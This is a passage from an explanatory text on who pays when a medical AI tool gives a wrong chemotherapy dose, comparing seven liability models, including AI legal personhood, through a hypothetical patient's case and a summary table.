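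In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most advanced autonomous robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Iong reports that no jurisdiction has adopted full electronic personhood.

Oncology-AI has no salary or savings, so a judgment against it can be paid only from money that people have set aside for it. A developer could give each system a small fund and keep the profits elsewhere. The threat of a fine may also not make the software safer, since its owner bears the cost. Iong adds that critics say blurring the line between people and machines threatens human dignity, and fear that the people who built or used the system would escape accountability.

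A legislature could require developers to carry generous insurance, which is simpler than making the software itself liable and keeps the claim against someone who can change the product. Supporters of software liability can reply that the law could require the same insurance for the software and let courts pursue its owners if the fund runs out. But with the owners already responsible for the insurance and any remaining debts, the patient would gain little from suing the software.

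### Ella's case under the seven models

The table compares who would pay Ella in three versions of her case. In the first, Oncology-AI wrongly recommends 4,500 mg and the doctor accepts it, although everyone takes reasonable care. In the second, the doctor approves the same recommendation without reading it. In the third, the tool rightly recommends 900 mg, but the doctor carelessly gives 4,500 mg. Under every model, Ella must link her injury to the dose. "Doctor" includes an employer that pays for the doctor's carelessness. The first row excludes any existing product liability claim.

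| Model | AI wrong, everyone careful | AI wrong, doctor careless | AI right, doctor careless | What else Ella must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nobody | Doctor | Doctor | Carelessness |
| Protection for doctors who use approved tools as intended | Developer, if the tool was defective | Doctor, unless the law also covers careless acceptance; developer, if the tool was defective | Doctor | A defect, or carelessness that the law doesn't protect |
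| Strict liability for developers | Developer | Developer, doctor or both | Doctor | A defect (in the stronger version, only wrong advice), or the doctor's carelessness |
| Enterprise liability, including AI errors | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Wrong AI advice, or carelessness by someone at the hospital |
| Liability that grows with autonomy | Nobody, because a doctor approved the dose; the developer if the AI had acted alone | Doctor | Doctor | Carelessness; for an autonomous system, a wrong dose despite proper use |
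| No-fault compensation | Fund | Fund | Fund | That her injury meets the scheme's definition |
| Legal personhood for AI | The AI's insurer or fund, if the law makes the AI liable without fault | The AI's insurer or fund, the doctor, or both | Doctor | Whatever the law requires for a claim against an AI, or the doctor's carelessness |
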